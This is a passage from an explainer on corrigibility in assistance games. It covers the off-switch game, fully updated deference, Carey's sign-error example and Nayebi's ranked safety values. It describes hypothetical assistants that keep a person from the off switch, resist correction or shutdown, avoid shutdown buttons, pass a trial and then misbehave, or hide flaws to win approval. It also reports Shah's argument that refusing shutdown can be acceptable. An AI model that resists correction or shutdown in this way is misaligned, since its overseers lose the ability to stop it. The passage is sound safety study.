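Longer games also lead to more complicated plans, which people judge less accurately. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but she would soon tire of a robot that asked before rinsing each plate. As with the pies, if an interruption lowers the reward by 1, an assistant that is more than 90 per cent sure should go ahead without asking. In the off-switch game this counts as bypassing her. But such an assistant may still stop when she tells it to, and many people would prefer it to one that never acts without permission.

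Corrigibility can also fail when several assistants work together. Agrawal and colleagues show that two assistants that would each defer alone also defer together if the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values. When the actions affect each other's value, each assistant may have a reason to act without waiting.

### Fully updated deference

As the assistant learns what the principal wants, it has less to gain from asking her. In the cookbook example, where p is the probability that she wants the space, the expected rewards are as follows.

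| p | Act at once | Ask, if she is never wrong | Ask, if she is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the trouble starts before the assistant is certain, because it can plan to learn more. Suppose the baker sees her sous-chef starting an apple pie and reaches for its off switch. The sous-chef concludes that she doesn't want apple, which leaves blueberry and cherry equally likely. The right pie is worth 10 if the sous-chef bakes it and 6 if the baker has to leave her other work and bake it herself.

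| What the sous-chef does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess between blueberry and cherry | 5 |
| Let her switch it off and bake the pie herself | 6 |
| Keep her from the switch, see which fruit she fetches, then bake | 9, if the delay costs 1 |

If only the first two options existed, the sous-chef would let her switch it off, even though she is the less efficient baker. The third option removes its reason to let her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this gap in their model, where the principal's decision is the only source of information about the reward. They wrote that if there were other sources, the assistant might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

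The assistant was willing to defer to the baker only because it expected her actions to fit what she wanted, and if they do, it can learn from them. If a designer convinced it that nothing it observed could reduce its uncertainty, it would have no reason to defer. It would act on the average reward, like the assistant in the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game.

None of this would do much harm if the assistant always ended up learning the true reward. Yudkowsky expects that, for any prior people currently know how to write down, its learning would end far from what they value. A sufficiently intelligent system could foresee where its learning would lead, so it would have a reason to resist correction from the start, and also to resist changes to its prior.

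To illustrate the problem, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it can learn from people. But if every reward it considers possible involves paperclips, it can only learn about colours from their protests.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

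*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can make an assistant reject correction. In its example, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and tells the assistant what to do. One time in ten, the assistant's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

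The faulty assistant is rightly uncertain about θ. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. Like the literal block-building assistant, it does the same thing whatever the principal does. In 5 per cent of games the error coincides with θ = 1, and she loses 50. These losses lower the average reward by 2.5, more than she can gain in all the other games.

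Ordering the faulty assistant to shut down does not help, because it assigns a lower value to shutting down than to continuing. Carey then considers an assistant hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The person can ask this assistant for the safe action and shut it down if it does something else, which earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only if the assistant cannot avoid the situation in which the button works. If it can, the faulty assistant will. A large reward for shutting down makes the assistant shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, and then it will avoid the button for the slightest advantage, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

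A test of the assistant's model may not reveal the error. One proposed safeguard has the assistant follow orders for a trial period and keep following them afterwards if it has predicted them badly. Suppose its software treats "turn the oven off" and "turn the oven down" as the same action, and always carries it out by turning the oven down. If the person keeps turning the oven off during the trial, the assistant predicts her perfectly, passes the test, and then leaves the oven on.

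Wrong assumptions about the person can be just as damaging. If she gives up on a jar of jam she can't open, an assistant that assumes she could have opened it will conclude that she doesn't want the jam. Or suppose an assistant builds a house, hides the house's flaws, and gets her approval. If it assumes she always makes the best possible decision, it will take her approval as evidence that she doesn't mind being misled. In both cases the assistant becomes more confident without good reason, which makes it harder to correct.

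In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell draws the related conclusion that an assistant whose model leaves out something the person cares about will always have some chance of choosing the wrong action, however long it learns from her orders.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The assistant should have no incentive to remove the module, even if its prior, its reward function or its list of actions is wrong. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but his attempts to eliminate the incentive failed.

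### Should it obey every order?

Shah accepts that an assistant may refuse to let people switch it off, and he does not think this alone counts against the framework. Parents who care about their toddler, for example, will not kill themselves because the toddler angrily wishes them dead. Hadfield-Menell argues that an assistant can improve on a person's decisions only by sometimes departing from her orders. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise allows the desired response to a shutdown request to vary with the situation.

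Shah also does not object to an assistant that eventually pursues a fixed reward. People fear fixed rewards because they expect to write the wrong one, but an assistant with the right model would take great care to find the right one. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand years on one question about the reward would use only a millionth of its time, and would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling what it achieves.

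But Shah agrees that nobody knows how to specify the possible rewards and the model of human behaviour correctly. He also concedes that the safety margins may be narrow, because a slightly wrong model of behaviour might lead to a slightly wrong reward, and that might be enough for a catastrophe. He is not sure it would be. People provide plenty of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, for example, and an assistant could learn from what they say as well as what they do.

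Few people dispute the mathematics. Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds if the prior and the reward function are free of errors. The results about mistakes, private information and longer games change the theorem's assumptions but do not contradict it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove another favourable result for CIRL assistants. Its conditions include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what she has observed.

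The main disagreement is about whether anyone can specify the model well enough. If they can, an assistant that refuses an order will usually be right, and fully updated deference is harmless. If they can't, the assistant may refuse when its reasoning has gone wrong, which is when people most need the off switch. Carey and Yudkowsky have the stronger case, because a safeguard against mistakes should still work when the model is mistaken. Neither the theorems nor a better model can settle the separate question of whether people would want an assistant to obey an order it correctly believes is a mistake.

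### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right, so that it no longer depends on what the assistant expects to learn. His assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off;
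2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that are hard to reverse;
5. the ordinary reward for the task.

The weights are far enough apart that doing better at the task cannot make up for acting without approval. If task rewards lie between −10 and 10, weights of 44, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his conditions in the most favourable case. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure about the cookbooks would gain 0.1 in task reward by not asking a person who errs 2 per cent of the time. It asks anyway, because not asking would lose it 88 on the first score.

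Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with private information, the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait for approval, whatever each side knows and however often the person makes mistakes. In the file-deletion example, always waiting lowers the average reward from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant and the person cannot talk. But Nayebi's game lets the assistant send messages, and by truthfully describing its code, it can earn the full 2.

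Waiting for approval does not guarantee a good result. If the cookbooks are worth keeping six times in ten and the principal approves every proposal without looking, she loses 2 on average. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, and his guarantee of benefit requires her to stop every action she should expect to be worse than shutting down.

He also extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves, allowing for small errors in learning the five scores. But this theorem applies only to very short-sighted assistants, because it requires every safety margin to exceed a bound on what later rounds could add. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and the bound is at least eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, compared with 0.8 in the example of the woman with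 the coffee grinder.

Nayebi says the method is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Developers would still have to teach a system what counts as waiting for approval, telling the truth or doing something irreversible. This list is much shorter than a list of everything a person might want, but an error in it could still matter. For example, an assistant that mistook silence for approval could throw out a sleeping person's cookbooks and still receive the full score for deference.
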